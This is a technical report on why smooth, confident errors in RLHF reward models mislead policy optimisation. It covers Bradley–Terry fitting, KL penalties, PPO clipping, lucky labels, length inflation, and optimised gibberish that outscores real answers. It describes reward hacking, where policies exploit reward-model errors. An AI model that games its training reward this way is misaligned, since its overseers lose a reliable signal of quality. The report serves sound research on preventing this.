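# Why a smoother, more confident reward model can mislead policy optimisation more strongly

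## Reward models, policies and false optima

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score for the answer's quality. Developers fit it to human judgements, usually records of which of two answers a person preferred, and then use its score as the target when they train a language model by reinforcement learning. This procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is a standard way of making chat assistants helpful. Its weakness is that training maximises the score (the proxy reward) even where it differs from the quality it is meant to measure (the true reward).

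The harm from a reward model's errors depends on their shape as well as their size. Smooth, confident errors can mislead a language model more than jagged or uncertain ones.

Answer length is a simple example. Suppose the answers that people compared ran from 50 to 300 words, and the longer one usually won because it included more of what the reader had asked for. A reward model that fits this pattern with a steady upward trend will score a 600-word answer above a 300-word one, and a 2,000-word answer higher still, though nobody compared answers that long and most readers would dislike the 2,000-word one. Training then moves gradually towards longer answers, and the score rises at every step. The 2,000-word answer is a false optimum, meaning a kind of answer that training can settle on because its proxy reward is high, even though its true reward is low. If the reward model's only mistake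 were instead to overrate answers of exactly 317 words, answers of 310 or 325 words would get no extra reward, so no trend would lead towards the error and training might never reach it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) also uses length as an example, and reports that trained models wrote very long answers where people would have preferred a short one.

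Measurements support part of this. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined three sets of comparisons and found that they favoured longer answers only slightly, in 55.7 to 63.1 per cent of pairs. The reward models trained on those pairs favoured length much more strongly, with correlations between score and length of 0.55 to 0.72. On web question answering, reinforcement learning then raised the average answer length from 100 to 230 tokens (word fragments), and only about 2 per cent of the gain in proxy reward remained when the researchers compared answers of similar length. An automated judge still preferred the trained model's answers 58 per cent of the time, but such a judge may itself favour length, so it is not clear that these answers had become worse.

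*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that ordinary training doubled the average answer length of the open model Qwen3-8B from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A training variant that discounts length brought comparable or better gains in quality at 1,178 tokens, so most of the added text did not improve the answers.

### From comparisons to a training target

Most current practice derives from InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs. To build the reward model, the team took a language model they had fine-tuned on examples of good answers, removed its final layer, and trained it to output a single number.

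To get from pairs to numbers one needs a rule that connects scores with choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. In the notation of Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), whose statistical survey is called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lightly adapted, it reads

$$P(y_A \succ y_B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_A) - r(x,y_B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

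Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_A$ and $y_B$ are two answers, $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score, and the left-hand side is the probability that a person prefers $A$ to $B$. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any score difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50 per cent, and the score difference is the log odds of the preference. Training picks the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, which amounts to minimising the loss

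$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $D$ is the set of comparisons, $y_w$ the winner of a pair, $y_l$ the loser, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over pairs. A pair in the right order with a gap of 1 contributes a loss of 0.31; the same gap in the wrong order contributes 1.31.

The loss depends only on the differences between scores. Adding ten points to every score leaves it unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written examples averaged zero. The size of each difference does matter, because it corresponds to a specific prediction about how people would choose.

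Next comes reinforcement learning. The language model in training is the policy, written $\pi$: a probability distribution over the answers it might give. It starts as a copy of a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the fine-tuned model from before. Training maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big],$$

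where $Q$ is the collection of training prompts, $y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)$ means an answer sampled from the policy, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the second term, the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average, over the policy's own answers, of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. It is zero while the two policies agree and grows as they part. With $\beta$ at 0.04, the standard setting of Singhal and colleagues, an answer that training has made ten times as probable costs about 0.09 points of reward.

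Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). It makes the policy less likely to collapse onto a single way of answering, and it keeps the answers close to those on which the reward model was trained. The second reason depends on where the training comparisons came from. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons were between answers from the fine-tuned models, so distance from the reference policy is a rough measure of distance from the comparisons. It is only rough because the formula has no term for how much data the reward model had about any particular answer.

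### One step of policy gradient

Nobody can compute the average over all possible answers, so training works from samples. The family of methods that does this is called policy gradient, and a step goes as follows. Sample some answers to a prompt. Score each with the reward model. Subtract the average score, which leaves each answer's advantage. Then adjust the policy's parameters so that answers with positive advantage become more probable and those with negative advantage less. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, write the common form of the estimate as

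$$\hat g = \hat{\mathbb{E}}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\hat A(x,y)\big],$$

adapted here to whole answers. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters, $\hat{\mathbb{E}}$ for the average over the sample, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the direction in parameter space that makes answer $y$ more probable, and $\hat A$ for the estimated advantage.

If a reward model gives one point per hundred words, answers of 100, 200, 300 and 400 words score 1, 2, 3 and 4. The average score is 2.5, so the advantages are −1.5, −0.5, +0.5 and +1.5, and the policy update makes the two longer answers more probable. Once the policy's answers average 400 words, a 400-word answer has an advantage of zero and a 500-word answer has a positive one. Because the advantage is relative to the policy's current average, a steady trend in the scores keeps pushing the policy in the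 same direction.

Versions of the method differ in how they get the average. RLOO and GRPO take it from several answers to the same prompt. PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, relies on a second network that predicts the expected reward, as *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) sets out for the language-model case. What PPO is known for, however, is clipping. Let $\rho$ be the probability of a token under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced the sample. PPO maximises the average of

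$$\min\big(\rho \hat A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A\big),$$

where "clip" cuts $\rho$ off at the two limits and $\varepsilon$ is a small number such as 0.2. If a token has positive advantage and its probability has already gone up by 20 per cent, a further increase gains nothing, and the incentive to go on disappears for that round. The gain in stability is large. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues report 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 with no clipping or penalty.

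Clipping does not guard against false optima, because each round limits the policy's change from its most recent version, not from the reference. A probability that rises by the full 20 per cent in each of 25 rounds ends up about 95 times as large. Clipping limits how fast the policy changes, while the reward model and the KL penalty determine where it ends up, although Gao and colleagues observed that PPO's built-in restraint also slows the drift away from the starting policy.

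### Capacity, smoothness and confidence

Reward models can differ in at least three properties that vary separately, although people often call a model "better" or "stronger" as if there were only one.

A reward model's capacity is how complicated a function it can fit, usually measured by its number of parameters. More capacity generally helps. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the true reward (represented by a stronger model's score) rose and then fell as optimisation continued, but it held up better with larger reward models. However, capacity alone doesn't determine whether a large model will fit a straight line or a jagged one through a region without data.

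A reward model, or its error, is smooth when it changes gradually between similar answers, so that one trend holds over a wide range. A reward of one point per hundred words is perfectly smooth, and a model with a single parameter could represent it, so a reward model doesn't need much capacity to be smooth. Lambert, in a textbook also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, says that reinforcement learning is more likely to exploit a reward function that is a smooth surface. He mentions this in passing and doesn't test it.

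A confident reward model gives answers widely separated scores, and therefore makes near-certain predictions about which one people prefer, with no allowance for missing data. If answer A scores 1 and answer B scores 0, the model predicts that 73 per cent of people prefer A. Doubling every score widens the gap to 2 and raises the prediction to 88 per cent. The order of every pair stays the same, so ranking accuracy (the share of pairs in the right order) does not change. If people in fact split 73 to 27, the doubled scores overstate the preference for A, and a test of ranking accuracy will not reveal the error.

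How much doubling the scores affects the policy depends on whether the objective includes a KL penalty. Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without one, and they expected a change of scale to make almost no difference because their optimiser, Adam, cancels the overall scale of the loss. With a KL penalty, doubling the scores has exactly the same effect as halving the penalty coefficient $\beta$.

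A single score also doesn't show how many similar examples the reward model was trained on. A gap of 2 between two answers implies an 88 per cent probability that the higher-scoring one is preferred, whether the answers resemble thousands in the data or none. In practice, smooth trends and misplaced confidence seem to occur together. Singhal and colleagues found that most score gaps in the training pairs were close to zero, and that where a reward model was confidently wrong, it had favoured the longer answer in the overwhelming majority of cases. This happened even though the recorded choices for those pairs were available in training to correct the model.

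### Overoptimisation, and when it happens

Overoptimisation is training a policy so far that the true reward falls while the proxy reward keeps rising. It is easy to confuse with overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same kind. Lambert identifies overfitting by comparing one measure across two sets of data, and overoptimisation by comparing two different measures. Gao and colleagues prefer to treat overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. The two views are compatible, but Lambert's is more useful here because a reward model can pass the ordinary test for overfitting and still be unsafe to optimise.

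For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy fell only from 72.4 per cent on the training groups to 69.6 per cent on the fifth, so the models had not merely fitted the preferences of particular people. The team still added a KL penalty to limit overoptimisation. The test used new contractors but not the new kinds of answer that a policy produces as it trains. It therefore could not measure what *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the reward-model generalization gap, which is the difference between how well the model predicts preferences on its training distribution and on the optimised policy's answers.

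Lambert's further claim that overoptimisation is unavoidable in RLHF, because a learned score is never the real goal, seems too strong. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant gives every answer the wrong score but ranks them all correctly, so selecting by it does no harm. It cites Khalaf and colleagues' analysis of methods that choose among sampled answers, in which true reward may also improve throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. Knowing that a reward model is imperfect is not enough to predict which of these will happen.

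Smooth, confident errors in a reward model mislead policy optimisation more strongly only under three conditions. The reward model must overrate kinds of answer that are absent or rare in its training data. Policy training must have a path to those answers, and the restraint on the policy must be too weak to stop it on the way.

The need for a path is less obvious than the other two conditions. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove for a simplified policy with a single prompt that wrong scores on initially improbable answers have a negligible effect on policy gradient, even when the gradients are exact rather than estimated from samples. For longer training runs, the guarantee holds only if those answers are even less probable at the start. In the length example, the path can even consist of correct scores. Longer answers really are better up to 300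 words, so accurate scores lead the policy to the edge of the data, and the same trend in the scores then leads it past that edge.

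## How a reward model comes to overrate answers it has never seen

In the length example, nobody compared answers of more than 300 words. A score that keeps rising up to 2,000 words, one that levels off at 300 and one that falls steeply after 300 all fit the comparisons equally well, because the Bradley–Terry loss includes only pairs that somebody compared. A wrongly high score can arise by luck, when a poor answer wins one of its few comparisons, or because the model extends a pattern beyond the data in which it held.

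### What comparisons leave undetermined

A reward model can be as simple as a table with a separate score for each answer. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) treats comparison data as a graph, with answers as points and a link between any two that people compare. If the links connect all the answers, directly or through others, and both answers in every linked pair win some of the time, exactly one set of scores fits the data best once their average is set to zero. If the graph has two unconnected parts, adding ten points to every score in one part leaves the loss unchanged.

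Annotators compare answers to the same prompt with each other, so real comparison data form a graph with thousands of separate parts. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that the zero level of the scores is therefore arbitrary for each prompt. This does little harm in policy gradient, which compares each answer with the average for its own prompt. An answer that nobody compared is a bigger problem, because it forms its own part of the graph and its score could be anything. The policy may still produce it alongside answers to the same prompt whose scores the data determine.

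The choice of pairs matters even when comparisons link all the answers. People may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and then no set of scores fits their choices exactly. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* proves that, when preferences are weak, training finds approximately a least-squares fit, with each pair weighted in proportion to how often it was sampled. The same preferences would therefore produce different scores under a different sampling plan.

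The classical theory of paired comparisons deals with tournaments. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) traces it to Bradley and Terry's 1952 work, and cites a 1957 result on when comparisons determine the scores and a more recent procedure that recovers the scores of $N$ players from on the order of $N \log^3 N$ comparisons. It warns that these results do not carry over directly to reward models, where one network has to score every prompt and answer. Reward models also get few comparisons per answer. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, so each answer appeared in only three to eight pairs, all from one ranking.

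A reward model scores unseen answers with the same parameters it uses for all other answers. In the usual design, as Liu and colleagues describe it, the language model turns a prompt and an answer into a list of numerical features $\phi(x,y)$, with 4,096 features in the open models LLaMA 7B and Mistral 7B. The score is a weighted sum of these features, $r(x,y)=\eta^\top\phi(x,y)$. If the features stay fixed, fitting the weights $\eta$ is a logistic regression on the differences in features between the two answers in each pair.

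The comparisons can leave the scores of some unseen answers undetermined. Let $v$ be a direction in which the two answers in a comparison never differ, so that $v^\top[\phi(x,y_w)-\phi(x,y_l)]=0$ for every pair. The weights $\eta$ and $\eta+cv$ then give the same loss for any number $c$, but the score of an unseen answer $z$ changes by $c\,v^\top\phi(x,z)$. If no compared answer contained a table, the weight on tables could be anything. With tens of thousands of comparisons, few directions are likely to be missing entirely, but the compared answers probably differ so little in many directions that the data barely constrain the corresponding weights.

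Training several reward models on the same data shows the effect. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten and used them to score the answer pairs of RewardBench, a public test set, on a scale from 1 to 20. They measured how much the models disagreed about the gap between the better and the worse answer. The variance of the gap averaged 2.37 on chat questions, a standard deviation of about 1.5. With that much disagreement, one model might predict a 62 per cent preference for an answer and another 88 per cent. On reasoning questions the variance averaged only 0.09, so the data determine some scores much better than others.

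The ten models were not fully independent, so they probably disagreed less than ten separate networks would have. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), a related paper by the same researchers, describes what appear to be the same models as ten output layers on one shared, frozen language model.

Those test answers were also ordinary. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that reward models that perform similarly on familiar data can give very different rewards once training has changed the policy. Training a policy against one reward model did not reliably raise its reward under another model trained on the same comparisons.

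### Lucky labels

Suppose the score of a reference answer is zero, and another answer beats it in 70 of 100 comparisons. If that answer's score is $s$, the loss is

$$-70\log\sigma(s) - 30\log\sigma(-s),$$

which is smallest where $\sigma(s)=0.7$, at $s=\ln(0.7/0.3)=0.85$. A higher score would fit the 70 wins better but the 30 losses worse.

If an answer is compared with the reference once and wins, its loss is $\log(1+e^{-s})$, which is 0.31 at a score of 1, 0.007 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10. The loss keeps falling as the score rises, so no finite score minimises it. The same is true of an answer that won 100 comparisons out of 100, but that answer would probably deserve a high score. A single win could well be luck. An answer with a 27 per cent chance of winning each comparison would often win one, but it would win ten out of ten only about twice in a million.

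*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) shows how a rarely compared answer can mislead a policy. Its example has one prompt and three possible answers, whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Simulated choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The data contain 1,000 comparisons of answer 1 with answer 2, but only one of answer 1 with answer 3. Answer 3 wins that comparison with probability $1/(1+e) \approx 0.27$. If it wins, its fitted score is infinitely far above that of answer 1, and a policy with a weak enough KL penalty settles on answer 3, even though its true reward is zero. In the other 73 per cent of cases, the score of answer 3 falls without limit, which is just as inaccurate but steers the policy away from a poor answer.

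More data would fix this if every pair kept its share of the comparisons, because the fitted scores would converge to the true ones. Zhu and colleagues show that the problem persists when some options stay rare as the data grow. For any dataset of more than 500 comparisons, they construct a case with three options in which the policy ends up on a worthless option with probability at least 0.09. The worthless option appears in one comparison on average. It appears exactly once about 37 per cent of the time and wins 27 per cent of those comparisons, so it has a single comparison and wins it roughly 10 per cent of the time. Language data resemble this case, because new prompts bring new answers that annotators compare only a few times.

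Many rare options make the problem worse, because optimisation favours the highest score. If ten options like option 3 were each compared with option 1 once, there would be a 96 per cent chance that at least one of them won, and one win is enough to mislead the policy. Finite errors can also mislead it. In another simulation with three options, Banerjee and colleagues added random errors to the true rewards, with the largest errors on the worst option. Policies trained on the resulting scores had a 39 per cent chance of doing worse than choosing at random.

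Developers often stop training long before scores grow without bound, and this helps more than one might expect. Zhu and colleagues prove that after a single gradient step from equal scores, each option's score is proportional to its wins minus its losses. The answer with 70 wins and 30 losses then leads the reference by forty times as much as the answer with one win. If training continues to the end, the order reverses and the answer with one lucky win scores highest. This may partly explain why a single pass through the comparisons works well for reward models.

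A prior (a penalty for scores far from a neutral value) has a similar effect. Adding $s^2/2$ to the loss lowers the lucky answer's score from infinity to 0.40, while the score of the answer with 70 wins falls only from 0.85 to 0.81. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), which turns tournaments between a model's answers into rewards, uses a prior to keep the scores of undefeated and winless answers finite.

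Zhu and colleagues propose changing the labels instead. In iterative data smoothing, each training round has two steps. The first updates the reward model on the current labels, and the second moves every label part of the way towards the probability that the model now predicts:

$$y_{t+1} = (1-\beta)\,y_t + \beta\,\sigma\big(r_{t+1}(A)-r_{t+1}(B)\big).$$

Here $y$ is the label for "A beat B", which starts at 1 if A won, and $\beta$ sets how fast labels change. With $\beta=0.7$, the value used in the language-model tests, a label of 1 and a prediction of 0.6 give a new label of 0.72. The reward gap that best fits this label is 0.94, so training no longer pushes the gap towards infinity.

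The method depends on the scores and labels changing at different speeds. When a pair has many comparisons, its scores get close to the truth before the labels change much, but when it has only one, the label moves towards one half while the scores have hardly left their starting values. Training has to stop in time because the equations have only one resting point, where every label is one half and every gap between scores is zero.

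In simulations with 60 comparisons among 10 or 20 options, ordinary training overfitted and led the policy to worse options, while smoothing avoided both problems. Subtracting an allowance for uncertainty from each score also failed, possibly because the scores had no upper limit. These results come from a single random seed. Zhu and colleagues then trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on comparisons labelled by a 6-billion-parameter model, whose score served as the true reward. When a policy was trained against an ordinary reward model, its true reward began to fall within a few thousand steps, but it kept rising when the reward model was trained with smoothed labels.

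That is good evidence that label noise contributes to overoptimisation, though it doesn't show that rare answers are the main cause in language models. The theory concerns a table of scores, and a network spreads the effect of each comparison over other answers. With fixed features, one gradient step on a pair changes the score of any third answer $z$ by

$$\Delta r(x,z)=\alpha\,\sigma(-d)\,\big[\phi(x,y_w)-\phi(x,y_l)\big]^\top\phi(x,z),$$

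where $\alpha$ is the step size and $d$ the current gap between winner and loser. Every answer with features more like the winner's gains, even if nobody ever compared it. If thousands of other comparisons involve the same features, they cancel most of the effect of one lucky label. Zhu and colleagues themselves allow that bias may contribute to overoptimisation as well as random noise, and bias does not average out in this way.

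### Trends that continue past the data

When a large share of the preferred answers have the same feature, the effects of those comparisons add up, and training may raise the feature's weight everywhere, including on prompts where it is irrelevant. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) gives high detail and polite tone as examples of such features. Training minimises the average loss over the whole dataset, so a feature that helps on most pairs can keep a high weight even if it misleads on some.

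A reward model can overrate answers unlike any it has seen even when every label is correct. Suppose that when two answers of between 50 and 300 words differ by 100 words, people choose the longer one 62 per cent of the time. This preference is mild, like those in the datasets that Singhal and colleagues examined. A straight line fits it with a slope of $\ln(0.62/0.38)=0.49$ points per hundred words. Extended to 2,000 words, the same line puts the long answer 8.3 points ahead of a 300-word one and predicts that 99.98 per cent of people will prefer it, although nobody was asked to compare answers that long.

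This error is smooth, whereas a lucky label raises the score of one answer and perhaps its close neighbours. The smooth error is also likely to recur in every reward model trained on the same comparisons. *Helping or Herding?* found that combining several reward models left some exploitable errors, because all the models made similar mistakes. A trend in the shared data could cause these shared mistakes. Agreement between reward models is therefore weak evidence that a high score is right.

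### Confidence without new evidence

Longer training can steepen the trend without any new information. If a reward model already puts every training pair in the right order, doubling all its scores still lowers the loss on every pair. For a pair whose scores differ by 1, the loss falls from 0.31 to 0.13 after one doubling and to 0.02 after a second. The data set no upper limit on the scale of the scores.

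When training scales up a reward model's scores to fit the training pairs, the scores of unseen answers grow too. If the model gives one point per hundred words, an unseen 2,000-word answer leads a 300-word answer by 17 points. Doubling the scores widens that lead to 34 points, a larger increase than for any pair in the training data.

Annotator disagreement and training time both limit this growth. If annotators split 70 to 30 on similar pairs and the model cannot distinguish those pairs, the loss is lowest at a gap of 0.85. The gap can grow without limit only if the model fits every label, including the mistaken ones, which a large network may do by memorising them over repeated passes. Growth also slows as training continues. Under plain gradient descent on a single pair, the gap $d$ grows at a rate of about $e^{-d}$ once it is large, so it increases with the logarithm of training time,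 and each further 2.3 points takes ten times as long. A reward model trained for only one pass over its data may therefore never become very overconfident in this way.

Ranking accuracy does not measure this excess, but the loss on held-out comparisons can reveal some of it. A model that orders 70 per cent of pairs correctly has an average loss of 0.61 if every reward gap is 1, and 1.22 if every gap is 4, because confident mistakes add more to the loss. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, the held-out loss of ordinary reward models began to rise after one or two passes through the training data. However, this check covers only answers like the held-out ones, so a model whose confidence is well calibrated for answers of 50 to 300 words can still be 99.98 per cent confident in a comparison involving a 2,000-word answer.

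*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) identifies predicted preference probabilities that converge to 1 as a common failure of Bradley–Terry reward models. It adds a term to the loss that penalises ever-larger gaps between two answers' scores, and proves that the best-fitting prediction then stays below 1. The paper's conclusion that this prevents overoptimisation of the reward model is too strong, because a limited gap can still favour the wrong answer and the proof does not establish which unseen answers get the higher scores.

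Some evidence suggests that the size of the gaps between scores matters separately from the order of the answers. *SoliReward* (2025) compared a video-generation reward model trained only on wins and losses with one that also learned from ties, which push scores together. Both models ranked videos with similar accuracy. The version with ties gave smaller advantages to the top-ranked videos and led to better results after policy training, although one of the three measures of those results was the team's own reward model.

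### How neural networks behave far from their data

The straight line in the length example was an assumption, and it takes experiments to find out whether a real network would continue it. Research on neural networks in general has found evidence for and against this, and the main results are several years old.

Some researchers predict that trends in a network's output continue beyond its training data. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive inputs through unchanged and set negative ones to zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function in each. A straight line therefore eventually crosses its last boundary, and beyond that point the output changes at a constant rate. Xu and colleagues (2020) studied this linear behaviour, and Hein and colleagues (2019) showed that ReLU classifiers become highly confident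 far from their training data.

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports the opposite tendency. Kang, Setlur and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets with three kinds of loss, then tested them on increasingly unfamiliar inputs, such as rotated digits or sketches in place of photographs. Predictions tended to drift towards a constant, often close to the best guess the network could make without seeing the input. For a classifier, that guess is the frequency of each class, so the network became less confident as inputs became less familiar.

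The researchers' explanation is that unfamiliar inputs produce features that fit the network's weights poorly, so the features shrink as they pass through the later layers and the fixed terms in each layer come to dominate the output. Most of the evidence comes from images. The one text experiment used Amazon reviews, and the researchers kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the model had classified wrongly, which could itself favour hesitant predictions.

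Kang and colleagues also report two exceptions to their main result. When they altered digits deliberately to fool a classifier, its predictions moved further from the constant, and the features grew instead of shrinking. When they added speckled noise to photographs, a network that estimated people's ages did not revert to the constant either, and its estimates rose with the amount of noise. The researchers suspect that it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. The same kind of network did drift back to the constant when the photographs were blurred, so predictions can revert for one kind of unfamiliar input and follow a learned trend for another. The exceptions are more worrying because they resemble policy optimisation, which selects answers for their high scores, more than the main result does.

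A reward model can still overrate very unfamiliar answers if its scores for them return to a constant. Those scores would differ little, so no trend among them would pull the policy further out, but they could all be too high. The Bradley–Terry loss is 0.69 whenever all answers get the same score, whatever that score is, so no constant is best. If the familiar answers to a hard prompt score around −3 and the constant happens to be 0, the unfamiliar answers will all score higher.

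None of these experiments used reward models trained on comparisons, and the ReLU argument does not transfer directly to language models. Most current language models rescale their features to a standard size just before the output layer, which limits the score. A trend in the score can therefore continue for some distance, but not indefinitely. Neither line of work shows whether the trend in a reward model continues as far as the policy can go, which is what matters for policy training.

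It is also unclear whether higher capacity makes a reward model smoother. It could make the model rougher, because a large network can give one lucky answer a high score without raising the scores of similar answers, whereas a small network would have to raise those too. But a larger language model may also be better at detecting when two differently worded answers mean the same thing, and so give them similar scores. Zhu and colleagues trained reward models of three sizes but reported only losses and rewards, which don't measure smoothness. A direct test would be to train models of several sizes on the same comparisons, then gradually lengthen or otherwise change answers beyond the range of the data and record the scores at each step.

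An unfamiliar answer doesn't usually get a high score just because it is unfamiliar. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) tested Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on the public test RewardBench 2. They report average scores of −3.42 for random tokens, +17.48 for answers by OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to +43.78 for gibberish found by optimisation.

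## Why smooth errors pull a policy harder than rough ones

Zhang and colleagues found optimised gibberish that outscored GPT-5's answers, but an ordinary language model would almost never write such text by chance. Policy gradient learns only from answers that the policy samples. Each step averages over these answers, which largely cancels errors that change quickly from one answer to the next but leaves gradual ones.

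### Averaging in one dimension

The effect is easiest to calculate when every answer is a single number $y$, as in this illustration made for this report. The policy is a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, and training moves only the mean. Every answer is equally good for now, so the mean moves only because of the reward model's error, $A\sin(wy)$, where $A$ is the height of the error and $w$ is how fast it changes. One full wave covers 6.3 units of $y$ at $w=1$ and 0.63 units at $w=10$.

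To find the average error, write an answer as $m+\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is its random distance from the mean. The addition formula for sines gives

$$\sin(wm+w\epsilon)=\sin(wm)\cos(w\epsilon)+\cos(wm)\sin(w\epsilon).$$

Since $\epsilon$ is as likely to be positive as negative, $\sin(w\epsilon)$ averages to zero. For a normal distribution, $\cos(w\epsilon)$ averages to $e^{-s^2w^2/2}$. The expected error is therefore

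$$\mathbb{E}\big[A\sin(wy)\big]=A\,e^{-s^2w^2/2}\sin(wm).$$

Policy gradient follows the slope of this average as $m$ changes, so the error's pull on the mean is $A\,w\,e^{-s^2w^2/2}\cos(wm)$. A larger $w$ makes the error steeper, which gives the factor $w$. But it also fits more positive and negative errors into the range that the policy samples, which makes the exponential factor shrink much faster than $w$ grows.

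At $m=0$ and $s=0.5$, the pull is $0.88A$ for the gradual error ($w=1$) and $0.000037A$ for the rapid one ($w=10$), about 24,000 times smaller. Yet the rapid error is larger on the answers this policy produces, with a mean square of $0.50A^2$ against $0.20A^2$ for the gradual one, so the reward model with the rapid error would do worse on a test of average accuracy.

Suppose the true reward falls by 0.5 for each unit of $y$, and set $A=1$. With the gradual error, training raises the mean to 0.97, where the proxy reward has risen by 0.24 and the true reward has fallen by 0.48. With the rapid error, training lowers the mean, towards better answers.

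The rapid error still harms training somewhat, because its pull is estimated from a limited number of samples. An estimate from a single answer has a standard deviation of about $1.4A$. Averaging 1,000 answers reduces this to $0.045A$, which is still far more than the pull itself. However, the direction of this noise changes at every step, so it mostly makes training slower and less steady.

Suppose the policy's answers average 217 words with a standard deviation of 100, and the reward model adds one undeserved point to answers of exactly 317 words. At the initial rate, raising the average by 100 words would gain about 0.0024 points. If the reward model instead added one point for every 100 extra words, the same increase would gain a full point, about 400 times as much.

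Researchers in robot control have studied this averaging for years, because small changes in a robot's movements can change its reward abruptly. *Smoothed Action Value Functions for Learning Gaussian Policies* (2018) describes the expected reward as a convolution, a moving average of the reward weighted by the policy. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) proves an equivalent result for tasks with many steps, where smoothing the value of each action gives the same values as acting with normally distributed noise.

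Wang, Herbert and Gao (2024), in *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods*, treat the policy's mean as a position and its variance as time. The average reward then obeys the heat equation, which describes how hot and cold spots even out. They trained a simulated one-legged robot to stand, using policies with standard deviations of 0.005, 0.05, 0.5 and 5 and five runs of each. Training went well only at 0.05 and 0.5, because the narrowest policy averaged out too little of the roughness and the widest averaged out too much of the reward.

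This averaging affects correct scores too. Wang and colleagues also started training a simulated two-propeller drone from its best possible policy, and performance dropped after one round and never recovered. The drone stays level only if both propellers push equally hard, so the true reward has a narrow spike there, which averaging removes. Averaging changes smooth scores less, so a smooth reward model can improve a policy more than a rough one where its scores are right and harm it more where they are wrong.

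### Narrow policies and single slopes

Rapidly varying errors matter more when the optimiser averages over a narrow range or not at all. The table gives the pull at $m=0$ in the one-dimensional model.

| Optimiser | Gradual error ($w=1$) | Rapid error ($w=10$) |
|---|---|---|
| Samples answers with $s=0.5$ | $0.88A$ | $0.000037A$ |
| Samples answers with $s=0.1$ | $0.995A$ | $6.1A$ |
| Follows the reward model's slope at one point | $A$ | $10A$ |

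With the narrow policy, the rapid error pulls six times as hard as the gradual one. Among errors of the same height, the one with $w=1/s$ pulls hardest, which means $w=2$ for the wide policy and $w=10$ for the narrow one. Much more gradual errors pull less because they are nearly flat. At $w=0.1$, the pull is about $0.1A$ for either policy. Whether an error counts as smooth therefore depends on how widely the policy's answers spread.

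Campo, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Band-limited Soft Actor Critic Model*, estimate that a policy averages out variations faster than about $\pi/(2s)$. This limit is 3.1 for the wide policy and 15.7 for the narrow one, so by this estimate only the wide policy averages out the rapid error. The averaging strengthens gradually with frequency, and a wave at the limit keeps 29 per cent of its height.

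A strong pull can still do little harm if it acts over a short distance. Suppose again that the true reward falls by 0.5 per unit, with $A=1$ and the narrow policy. The rapid error moves the mean only to 0.15, which lowers the true reward by 0.07. The gradual error pulls less strongly but moves the mean to 1.04, which lowers the true reward by 0.52, about seven times as much. A narrow policy tends to move farther under gradual errors than under rapid ones, which trap it near where it already is.

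An optimiser that follows the slope at a single point does no averaging. *Smoothed Action Value Functions for Learning Gaussian Policies* makes this criticism of deterministic policy gradient, a method for robot control that differentiates a learned value function. But an optimiser that averages the slopes at many sampled points has the same expected pull as ordinary policy gradient, because the average of the slopes equals the slope of the average. Campo and colleagues study a method of this kind, soft actor-critic, and find that it doesn't exploit narrow peaks in the learned value.

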